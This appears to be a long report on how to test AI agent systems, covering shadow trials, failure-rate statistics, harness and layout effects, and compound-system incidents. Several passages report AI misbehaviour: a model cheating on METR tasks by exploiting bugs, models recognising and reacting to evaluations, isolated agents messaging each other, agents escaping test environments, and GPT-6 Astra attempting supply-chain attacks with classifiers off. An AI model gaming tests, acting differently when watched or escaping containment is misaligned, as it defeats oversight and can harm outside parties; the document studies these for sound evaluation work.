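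**Comparing one step at a time** avoids divergence. The tester gives the new system the history of the old run up to a certain step, records what it would do next, and then moves to the next step of the old run. The replay in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* works this way, giving the model the exact context of each recorded decision.

In this method, the new system always continues from the old system's work. It never deals with the consequences of its own mistakes, so it can agree with the old system at nearly every step and still go badly wrong when it works alone. The method can also penalize differences that don't affect the outcome. If the new system asks for a photo immediately and the old one asks two steps later, the comparison counts several disagreements, even though both systems might have paid the same refund.

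Replays can also lose cases for technical reasons. The evaluation of the smaller model covered only 880 of 1,604 cases, because the other prompts were too long for the setup that would run it. Long prompts may well come from more complicated decisions, so the agreement rate could be lower on the cases the developers left out.

**Restarting from recorded states** reduces the number of steps that need simulated replies, but doesn't eliminate them. The tester saves the state of the database, files and conversation at several points, loads one of these states into a copy of the environment, and lets the new system continue from there. Huo and colleagues describe tools that restart an agent from the point of a fault to repair a run, but they also note that developers lack practical ways to replay failures deterministically enough. A saved state may be incomplete, or out of date by the time the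 tester uses it. For example, a return deadline that was two days away on Tuesday has passed by Friday unless the tester also resets the clock. Because every saved state comes from the old system's runs, situations that only the new system would get into remain untested.

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials together with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past records to estimate what a different way of deciding would have achieved. It relies on cases in which the old system happened to do what the new one would do, since their real consequences are known. Suppose the old system refuses a certain kind of doubtful request 20% of the time, at random, and the new one would always refuse it. The refused requests show how customers react, and each one counts five times, as in importance sampling. With three such steps in a row, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of runs match the new system's choices,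 and each counts 125 times, so a few unusual customers could determine the result. The method also fails if the old system never does what the new one would do.

### A study of component upgrades

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured what shadow operation adds to isolated tests. They simulated a robot arm with three separate skills: grasping an object, aligning it and putting it in place. For each skill they prepared 6 harmless new versions and 8 with planted faults, for a total of 42.

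They first checked a new version's declared interface and permissions, then tested it in isolation with noise, delays and unavailable tools. In the shadow phase, the old and new versions received the same inputs, but only the old one controlled the arm. Since one arm can't follow two sets of commands, the design runs the new version in a parallel simulator, the first of the remedies above.

The isolated tests accounted for 60% of the detections, and shadow operation for the other 40%. The table shows the average number of detections in each repetition of the experiment. Qin and colleagues don't state the number of additional stalls, but the percentages imply about 7.

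| Problem with the new version | Found in isolation | Found only in shadow operation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions near or beyond the permitted limits | 24 | 17 |
| Stalls that end in a timeout | 18 | about 7 |
| Weaker recovery after a failure | 6 | 0 |
| Unstable retrying | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 48 | about 32 |

*Unstable retrying* was the only problem that the isolated tests missed completely. Some new versions retried more often when observations arrived with live timing. The isolated tests included delays, but apparently not the pattern that triggered this behaviour. Testers can imitate only the timing problems they have thought of, which is a good argument for also using live inputs.

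The 40% is a share of detections, not of faulty versions. There were about 80 detections but only 42 versions, so one faulty version could evidently cause several detections. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of the faulty versions would have passed the isolated tests. It also doesn't show how much shadow operation would have found by itself, because it counts only what the isolated tests had missed.

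A better measure of the benefit is the share of activated versions that went on to behave unsafely. This was 0% with the full procedure and 6.2% without the shadow phase, while the average success rate hardly changed (67.7% and 67.2%). However, Qin and colleagues calculated the figures for the variant without the shadow phase from the records of the full procedure. They write in one place that a partial rerun confirmed these figures to within two percentage points, but elsewhere they list an independent rerun of the same variant as future work.

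The "live" inputs were simulated. In the faster of the two environments, the shadow phase took about 4 milliseconds per version, whereas a shop might run one for weeks. The researchers planted the faults themselves, choosing them to match the types of problem their procedure checks for. The study supports the claim that shadow operation finds problems that isolated tests miss, but the 60:40 split probably won't hold for other systems.

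Monitoring has to continue after the release because conditions can change. When Qin and colleagues changed them after activating a new version, for example by adding sensor noise, returning to the old version restored safe operation in only 79.6% of attempts. The shop would also have the problem that reinstalling the old refund system wouldn't recover money the new one had already paid out.

### Silent trials in hospitals

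*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is caused by an obstruction. The model's developers measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction a higher score than a randomly chosen infant without one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The model's AUC fell from 0.90 before the silent trial to 0.50 during it. The developers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial data. The second set matters because a model adjusted to one set of patients will often do well on those patients. The doctors didn't see the useless predictions, so no infant's treatment depended on them.

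The change in image format is a fault in the connection between two parts. Neither testing the model on its original images nor testing the imaging equipment could have revealed it. But the case is unusually clear, and it doesn't show how often silent trials find a problem this serious.

Other silent trials may be less informative. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a worldwide review found that hospitals run them in very different ways and have no formal guidelines to follow. Some trials reported measures of no clinical use, and others did not describe how the model performed in the clinic. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a system ran in shadow mode unless the tester also states what the new system received, who judged its decisions and what would have stopped the release.

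### A new checker for a language-model agent

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow phase for a new checker in a live language-model agent. The checker looked for plausible but wrong output. One of its rules treated repeated stock phrases as a sign that the agent had made up content.

On the first day, the rule raised a false alarm. About ten of the agent's sources contained a star rating in the same format, and the checker flagged this legitimate repetition as invented text. If the checker had already been in control, the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers changed the rule that same day to flag repeated descriptive sentences and ignore repeated ratings.

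Their offline test had not revealed the defect, since the checker got the same score before and after the repair, detecting all six failures and raising no false alarms on the four harmless cases. Four harmless cases were evidently too few to include a page of star ratings, and one appeared in the first day of live inputs.

The official shadow period then ran for 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, without an alarm. The developers had decided in advance how to treat irregular days, such as a day when the host computer shut down, so they could not choose the days that suited them. This is good evidence that the repair worked, although 26 days is too short to rule out rare false alarms.

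The absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that the checker detects real failures, because a checker that had stopped working on the first day would also have raised none. The developers could test whether it detects failures by inserting known errors into the copies of the agent's output that it receives. This fault injection would use live inputs but put no user at risk, because the shadow checker's verdicts have no effect.

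## What a test result allows one to claim

A test result can support three kinds of claim about failures. Each claim in this table needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is possible | The refund system can pay a customer twice | One run in which it happened, with a log that confirms it |
| The failure has a certain rate under the test conditions | With an outdated record, the system decides 60% of cases wrongly | Many independent runs, an oracle, and an exact description of the conditions |
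| The failure has a certain rate in use | The system decides 5% of customers' cases wrongly | All of the above, plus test cases that resemble real ones and the frequency of each condition |

A single run can prove that a failure is possible, but no number of clean runs can rule it out. The failure is relevant to real use only if the conditions that caused it can also occur outside the test. If a shop's system pays twice only because the tester's substitute payment service loses every confirmation, the shop has learned little about how the system will handle its customers' cases.

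Stress tests mostly support the claims in the first two rows. OpenAI warned that results from its joint evaluation with Anthropic, which used environments designed to be difficult, do not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes software stress testing as more "an aid in debugging" than a way to measure dependability. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 20, but software usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much load. An agent may therefore cope with a complete database outage and still fail on a record that is one day out of date.

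### From a stress test to a failure rate in use

Suppose the refund system fails in 60% of cases when the order record is outdated and in 4% otherwise. If 2% of real cases involve an outdated record, the overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.012 + 0.0392 = 0.0512, or 5.1%.

In 1,000 cases, the shop should expect about 51 failures, 12 of them in cases with an outdated record. It would expect 40 if every record were current, so keeping the database up to date would prevent about 11.

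The stress test provides the 60% but not the 2%. If the tester doesn't know how often records are outdated, the answer can vary widely:

| Share of cases with an outdated record | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 20.8% |

A tester who doesn't know what share of cases have an outdated record can say only that the failure rate lies between 4% and 60%. A short look at the logs narrows this range. If 20 of 1,000 logged cases had an outdated record, the 95% interval for the share is about 1.2% to 3.1%, which puts the failure rate between 4.7% and 5.7%.

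That range leaves out the uncertainty in the 4% and the 60%. If the tester measured each in 100 runs, the 4% has an interval of about 1% to 10%, and nearly all of this uncertainty carries over to the overall rate. The 60% has an interval of about 50% to 70%, but this changes the overall rate by only 0.2 points either way, because the fault is rare. The tester would therefore learn more about the rate in use from extra clean runs than from extra stress tests.

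Failures can also be concentrated on a few days, which an average does not show. If the 2% comes from the database being out of date for one whole day in every 50, a shop with 1,000 requests a day has about 40 failures on an ordinary day and 600 on a day when it is out of date.

### What a series of successes proves

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n successes can ask how large p could be before such a result becomes too unlikely, usually below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

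p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 300 clean runs therefore show that the failure rate is at most 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a series of 300 clean runs would occur only about 4.9% of the time.

A single failure in n runs raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 470 runs instead of 300 to claim a rate below 1%. Starting a new series after each failure and reporting only the clean one doesn't remove the need for more runs. If the true failure rate is 1%, a tester who tries 20 separate series of 300 runs has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean series.

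According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer has no earlier knowledge of a system and it runs for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The system therefore has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. For the refund system, 300 clean runs give a 23% chance that the next 1,000 requests, about one day's work, will also pass without failure.

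The 3/n rule requires independent runs, so repeating a small number of tasks weakens it. In the worst case, each task has the same result every time, and only the number of different tasks counts:

| 300 clean runs, made up of | Bound if all runs are independent | Bound if each task always has the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | 1% | 1% |
| 60 tasks, 5 times each | 1% | 5% |
| 10 tasks, 30 times each | 1% | 26% |

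Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Measuring pass^k requires repeated runs, but to bound the failure rate, the tester should use the same budget to run as many different tasks as possible. These tasks should be a random sample of real cases, because results from three hundred easy refunds are weak evidence of how the system handles split deliveries.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

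*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which Butler and Finelli published in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper, calculates how long testing would take for the strictest requirements. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time between failures is about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

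Repairing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure became 3.7 times as long between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total testing time became 11.7 times as long. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

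Combining several versions would make failures much rarer if the versions failed independently. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 cases would then fail together once in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low rates, because the joint failures are too rare to observe. The versions compared earlier were far from independent.

This argument matters mainly for failures that must almost never happen, such as emptying the shop's account. Most of the refund system's errors are common enough, at a few percent of cases, that a few hundred varied cases can measure their rate reasonably well. To show that the system empties the account in fewer than one in a million cases, the shop would need three million clean runs. At the 0.8 cents per run that Gupta paid, these would cost about $24,000, which is affordable. Finding suitable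 cases is much harder, since a shop with 1,000 requests a day needs more than eight years to receive three million. At two minutes per result, checking them would take an employee 100,000 hours.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They argue that other doubts then become more important, especially whether the harness and the oracle are trustworthy. If an oracle always misses a certain kind of wrong refund, increasing the number of runs from 300 to three million will not reveal it.

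They also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, although others have often attributed such a limit to them. How much a test can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They recommend stating every claim with its confidence level, for example "a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

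### Prior evidence, rare-event simulation and limits on damage

**Prior evidence**, such as a team's success with similar systems, can support a stronger claim than the test alone. Littlewood and Strigini show that it usually helps less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all n projects where it was used and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system doesn't meet its requirement. They also show that 1,000 hours of testing without failure can't justify claiming a typical lifetime of a million hours unless one essentially believed that claim before the test.

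The calculation assumes that the new project is like the old ones, but the researchers know of no good measure of similarity for software. The same problem arises when a new language model replaces an older one.

**Rare-event simulation** makes rare conditions common in the test and then corrects the results to account for this, as the importance sampling described earlier does. Suppose two independent faults each occur in 1% of cases, and the refund system fails half the time when they coincide. Such a failure then happens in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005% of cases. An ordinary test would need about 20,000 runs on average to produce one such failure, but a test that inserts both faults needs about two.

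This saves a lot of testing, but the result now depends on the assumed probabilities. If one network outage causes both faults, they may coincide in 1% of cases, which would make the failure rate 0.5%, a hundred times higher. The simulation also covers only the conditions that someone has included in it.

A system does not need a very low failure rate if the damage from its failures is limited. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing a system's surroundings so that they do not depend on ultra-reliable software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that forbid assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk has to come from separate safety mechanisms in the plant.

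The refund shop could have its payment service reject automatic refunds above 100 euros and stop after 2,000 euros a day. Unjustified refunds could then cost at most 2,000 euros a day, however often the language models fail. The shop would still have to verify the program that enforces these limits, but a short program with fixed rules is far more likely to be faultless than a language model. The limits wouldn't help customers whom the system wrongly refuses a refund, so the shop would also need to let them appeal.

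For AI agents, this seems the most useful of the three replies, because it relies least on predicting how a model will behave. It works only if the agents cannot change or get around the limit.

### Unlisted faults and updated parts

The 5.1% upper estimate covers two conditions, current and outdated records. Real cases will include some the tester never thought of, such as an order in a currency the shop has just introduced. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this, which is to assume the system fails whenever an assumption behind the test doesn't hold. If 1% of real cases fall outside the tested conditions, the upper estimate becomes 0.99 × 5.1% + 1% = 6.1%.

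The shop can estimate the 1% by comparing a random sample of live cases with its list. If 300 cases contain nothing unlisted, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1%. That bound is good enough for ordinary errors but useless for a failure that must stay below one in a million, because failures in unlisted cases alone could far exceed that rate.

A test result also applies only to the version that the tester ran. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and make the software less reliable, with no limit on how much. To be confident that the repaired software is at least as reliable as before, the tester has to run it for a long time again without failure. If the shop changes some part of its system every week and tests each version on 300 cases, these tests alone can never support a claim that the version in use has a failure rate below 1%.

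In a multi-component system, changing one part can affect how the others behave. A new lookup agent might write longer order records, and the unchanged decision agent might then overlook the line about an earlier refund. Model providers can also update a model without changing its name, so the shop should record the exact version where the provider offers one. Results from before a change are still some evidence about the new system, especially if the change is small and the old and new versions give the same answers on the same cases.

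### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to notice a test *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. When one test and one real interaction were picked at random, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

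These figures show what models can do when asked, but not whether they think about the question during their work. The records also influenced the result. In one comparison, every model was more likely to judge records as real use when Claude Opus 4.5 had written them.

Recognition distorts a test only if the model also acts on it. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests but also mistakes 20% of real cases for tests. It breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it believes it is in a test and in 5% otherwise. The test then gives a rate of

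0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%,

while the rate in use is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

More runs would make the 1.8% figure more precise without correcting its error. The error can also go the other way, since a model may behave worse in a test if it believes its actions have no consequences.

Researchers disagree about how often models change their behaviour when they notice they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little effect on how reasoning models with published weights behaved on benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test reduced hidden rule-breaking. The results differ partly because the models and tasks differ. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized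 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which even the direction of the effect varied between models.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned the possibility of a test in fewer than 5% of responses under every condition. This is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

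Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. The shop could also compare its test results with those from shadow operation, where the requests come from real customers. If the system fails about equally often in both, recognition probably has little effect on the average failure rate. A large difference could be due to recognition or to real cases being harder.

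### When the scoring rule decides the result

The same runs can support different claims, depending on what counts as a success. Suppose the refund system decides 70 of 100 cases correctly and 10 wrongly, and sends the other 20 to an employee. Its success rate is 70% if a transfer counts as a failure, 87.5% if the tester leaves transfers out, and 90% if a transfer counts as a success.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a much larger effect in June 2026. It was measuring the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

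| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. According to The Decoder, METR designed only five of its 228 tasks to take 16 hours or more, so any estimate in that range rests on very little evidence.

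Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule for someone who wants to use the model, because a program that only fools the test is useless to them. But the model might have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks it cheated on, so the 11.3 hours may understate its ability. If the tester misses some of the cheating, those attempts count as successes and overstate the model's ability. METR also believes that the instructions and the harness can influence how often a model cheats, so part of the result may depend on the test setup.

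METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research work. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This prior evidence supported the conclusion better than the test did.

A tester should choose the scoring rule before the first run and publish the number of runs in each category. Readers with a different use in mind can then calculate their own rate.

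### Runs that influence each other or leave the test

All the bounds above assume that the runs are separate. In an August 2026 report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

When runs influence each other, even a large number of them can provide very little evidence. By the formula for the effective number of votes, 1,200 runs whose results have an average correlation of 0.1 are worth about 10 independent ones. If all 1,200 were clean, the 3/n rule would suggest a bound of 0.25%, but the evidence would be closer to that from 10 clean runs, which support a bound of about 26%. Agreement between the runs would also mean less, since one agent's answer could have spread to the rest. Testers therefore need to check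 that runs are isolated, for instance by running some tasks alone and comparing the results with those from parallel runs.

A test can also affect people outside it, and a small trial without incidents is poor evidence that the test environment is secure. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that misconfigured tests had reached the real systems of three organisations. It counted six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a trial of 300 runs would have about a 99% chance of missing the problem.

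Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Anthropic concludes that these environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system in which its models run. This matters especially for stress tests run with the usual safeguards switched off. The refund system's test environment should have no credentials for the real payment service and no connection to it, since telling the agents that the payments are simulated would not be enough. Someone should verify both conditions before the first run and monitor the environment's connections during the test.

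## How testing the whole system compares with testing the model alone

Testing a model alone is much easier than any of the system tests. A model that only answers questions has no tools for breaking out of its test environment, so the tester doesn't have to isolate runs, block payments or reset a database. A program can often mark the answers against a key. Testing the model alone also has two other advantages.

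### Cost, comparability and attribution

There are usually far more possible systems to test than parts. If the shop is considering five versions of each of the refund system's three parts, it has 15 parts to test but 125 possible systems. When tests are expensive, testers also run fewer tasks, which makes the results less precise. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups of agents on six benchmarks. On two of them, each task needed its own simulated computer, so the researchers used only 20 tasks per combination. The success rates on those two benchmarks are typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

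A model's score is also useful to more people. The refund system's success rate is useful mainly to the shop, while thousands of developers can use a public benchmark to choose between models from different companies. They can compare the models fairly only if the testers gave every model the same tasks under the same conditions.

The third advantage is attribution. If two tests differ only in the model, any difference in their results comes from the model or from chance. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that testing a whole application shows its results but not how they came about. It gives the hypothetical example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The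 language model then writes a crisis response, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. A test of the whole chatbot would reveal the overreaction, but someone would have to examine the parts to find out whether to change the database query, the classifier or the model. Different companies often supply these parts, so the answer also determines who has to fix the problem.

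In this example, though, each part may have done what its developers intended. Testing the parts separately can find defects within a part, but not those that exist only in their combination.

### The same model in two harnesses

Even a single-model evaluation usually also tests the harness, the software that connects the model to the task. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar games, an agent has to work out each game's rules and goals without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The run with the adapted harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

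The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported the scores from both harnesses on the day the model launched.

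Memory apparently mattered more than how long the model could think. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens (pieces of text) in the adapted one, probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to work out the same rules again.

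Neither score is the model's "true" ability. A developer who plans to use OpenAI's harness should go by the 99.9%, while a comparison between companies needs a common harness. But a common harness can put models that rely heavily on retained reasoning at an unfair disadvantage. If each company supplies its own harness, it can gain an unfair advantage by tuning that harness to the benchmark.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits retained reasoning and condensed conversations with tripling OpenAI's scores. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this claim, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

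Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra led by 55 points. The other 37 points came from the change of harness.

An effect this large is probably unusual. The games are long, and the agent has to discover their rules, so losing its earlier reasoning does more damage than it would in a test of separate questions. Still, most evaluations, including the Princeton reliability study, use only one harness per benchmark, so readers can't tell from them how much the harness contributes to a score.

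### A test without the safeguards

Testers can also remove a component. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers look for attempts to use the model for hacking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in the Institute's simulation, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source software, trying to reach its targets through software that others rely on.

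OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers in the surrounding system, and later detection of misuse. The Institute's figures are therefore for the model with its trained refusals but without the classifiers. The refund system's error rate likewise depends on whether the test includes the checker.

Switching the classifiers off is a sensible way to learn how the model itself behaves and what could happen if someone gets around them. With them on, the tester might see few attacks and learn little about the model. But results with the classifiers off do not show how often an ordinary customer's agent would carry out an attack.

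The tester can't reliably calculate that figure from separate tests either. Suppose the model attempts an attack in 20% of runs and the classifiers stop 90% of attacks in their own test. The tester would then expect 2% of runs (20% × 10%) to end in a completed attack. But if the model tries another route each time it is blocked, up to three in total, and the classifiers judge each one independently, an attack gets through in 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the runs where the model attempts one, which raises the overall rate to 5.4%. The rate could also be lower than 2%.

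A result should therefore name the components that were present. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires any claim about robustness to identify the model or system tested, the behaviour that counts as acceptable, and the conditions. The researchers drew up 43 requirements for audits from 74 earlier publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners mostly agreed with the list, and their comments led to one addition, about components controlled by outside companies. Their agreement shows that they consider the requirements relevant, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow them find more problems.

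### One agent compared with a group

Kim and colleagues measured how results change when the same model works in a group. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks cover web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Each model worked alone and in four layouts:

- In an *independent* group, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
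- In a *centralised* group, a coordinator divides the task among three agents and checks their results.
- In a *decentralised* group, three agents debate and try to agree.
- A *hybrid* group has a coordinator but also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

Every layout used the same tools and task instructions, and the single agent got extra steps to compensate for the lack of other agents. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Testing the models only as single agents would have required 52.

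| Layout | Success | Error rate | Errors relative to one agent | Trace-level factor | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1 | 1 | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

The study's most quoted numbers, 17.2 and 4.4, are what the 2026 version of the paper calls "trace-level" factors. They estimate, from the records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as many tasks as one agent. That would be impossible, because one agent failed 53.4% of tasks, and a group that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

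It isn't clear what the 17.2 measures. Independent agents have the highest factor, even though they exchange no messages and the paper's breakdown of errors lists no coordination failures for them. The factor also had no clear relationship with performance once the researchers accounted for their other measures (p = 0.66).

Kim and colleagues report task-error ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3, but the success rates in their table give ratios of 0.98 to 1.18. Two of those rates, for one agent and for the centralised group, match averages over only four of the six benchmarks. Averaging over all six gives a ratio of about 1.03 for the centralised group, which doesn't change the conclusion that, on average, groups that communicated failed about as often as one agent. Those groups took roughly four to six times as many turns.

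These averages combine tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, the centralised group reduced the error rate from 65% to 37%, because agents could study company filings and news at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, the error rate rose from 43% for one agent to 83% for the independent group. Testing the model as a single agent would not have revealed either change.

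A model's general score predicts even less. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models with the same score on a widely used index of reasoning, knowledge and coding tests. On 100 web-browsing tasks, GPT-5.2 working alone succeeded in 45%, Gemini 3 Pro in 36% and Gemini 3 Flash in 34%. In their best groups, the three reached 48%, 50% and 48%, so GPT-5.2's lead disappeared. Chance could explain part of that lead, since each figure has a standard error of about 5 points.

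The researchers also built a formula that predicts the best layout from a model's index score and some properties of the task and the layout. It was right for 87% of the combinations they had held back. For the three newer models, however, it always predicted the hybrid group, which was never the best layout. A shop would do better to test a few layouts on its own tasks than to rely on the formula.

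Results can also depend on the order in which agents speak. In *Position*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate, and had them speak in turn to decide on invented credit applications. They tried all 24 possible orders. With a small Llama model (3 billion parameters), the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95%, and it was lowest when the risk manager spoke first. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Elsewhere it gives a spread of 59 points for small models, and both 14 and more than 21 points for large ones. Even a 14-point spread would matter to applicants, and a test of one agent could not detect it.

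Layout and model both affect safety, although layout had a much larger effect in the experiments with damaged messages. In tests by Bajaj and colleagues, four agents voted separately and a judge made the final decision. With this layout, the small model approved 95% of applicants with poor credit, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model approved 75%. This difference contradicts their conclusion that safety depends only on how agents interact and not on the size of the model.

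### Failures between parts that work

Combinations of components fail in practice as well as in experiments. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose language model answered questions from a collection of documents. The system found relevant documents with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A scheduled job switched the documents to a newer embedding model but left the old one in place for the questions. The two sets of numbers were no longer comparable, so the search returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody noticed until a user complained nine days later.

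Both embedding models and the language model worked, so testing each one alone would have given the same good results before and after the change.

Paul and Nandy collected 150 such incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure in five categories:

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 38 | The search index is out of date |
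| Generation of text | 31 | The model invents facts when its documents are poor |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration (the code that directs the parts) | 28 | The system retries endlessly |
| Integration (data passing between parts) | 24 | Two parts read a value differently |

Only 31 of the 150 incidents began with the generation of text, and some of those had a cause further upstream. The model's share of failures in general may not be a fifth, because Paul and Nandy included only systems with at least two interacting AI components and incidents with a documented cause. A failed database connection is probably easier to document than a model's misjudgement.

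In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong results while all its health checks passed. Teams took 4.2 days on average to discover these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true gap is probably larger, since the collection cannot include silent failures that nobody has discovered yet.

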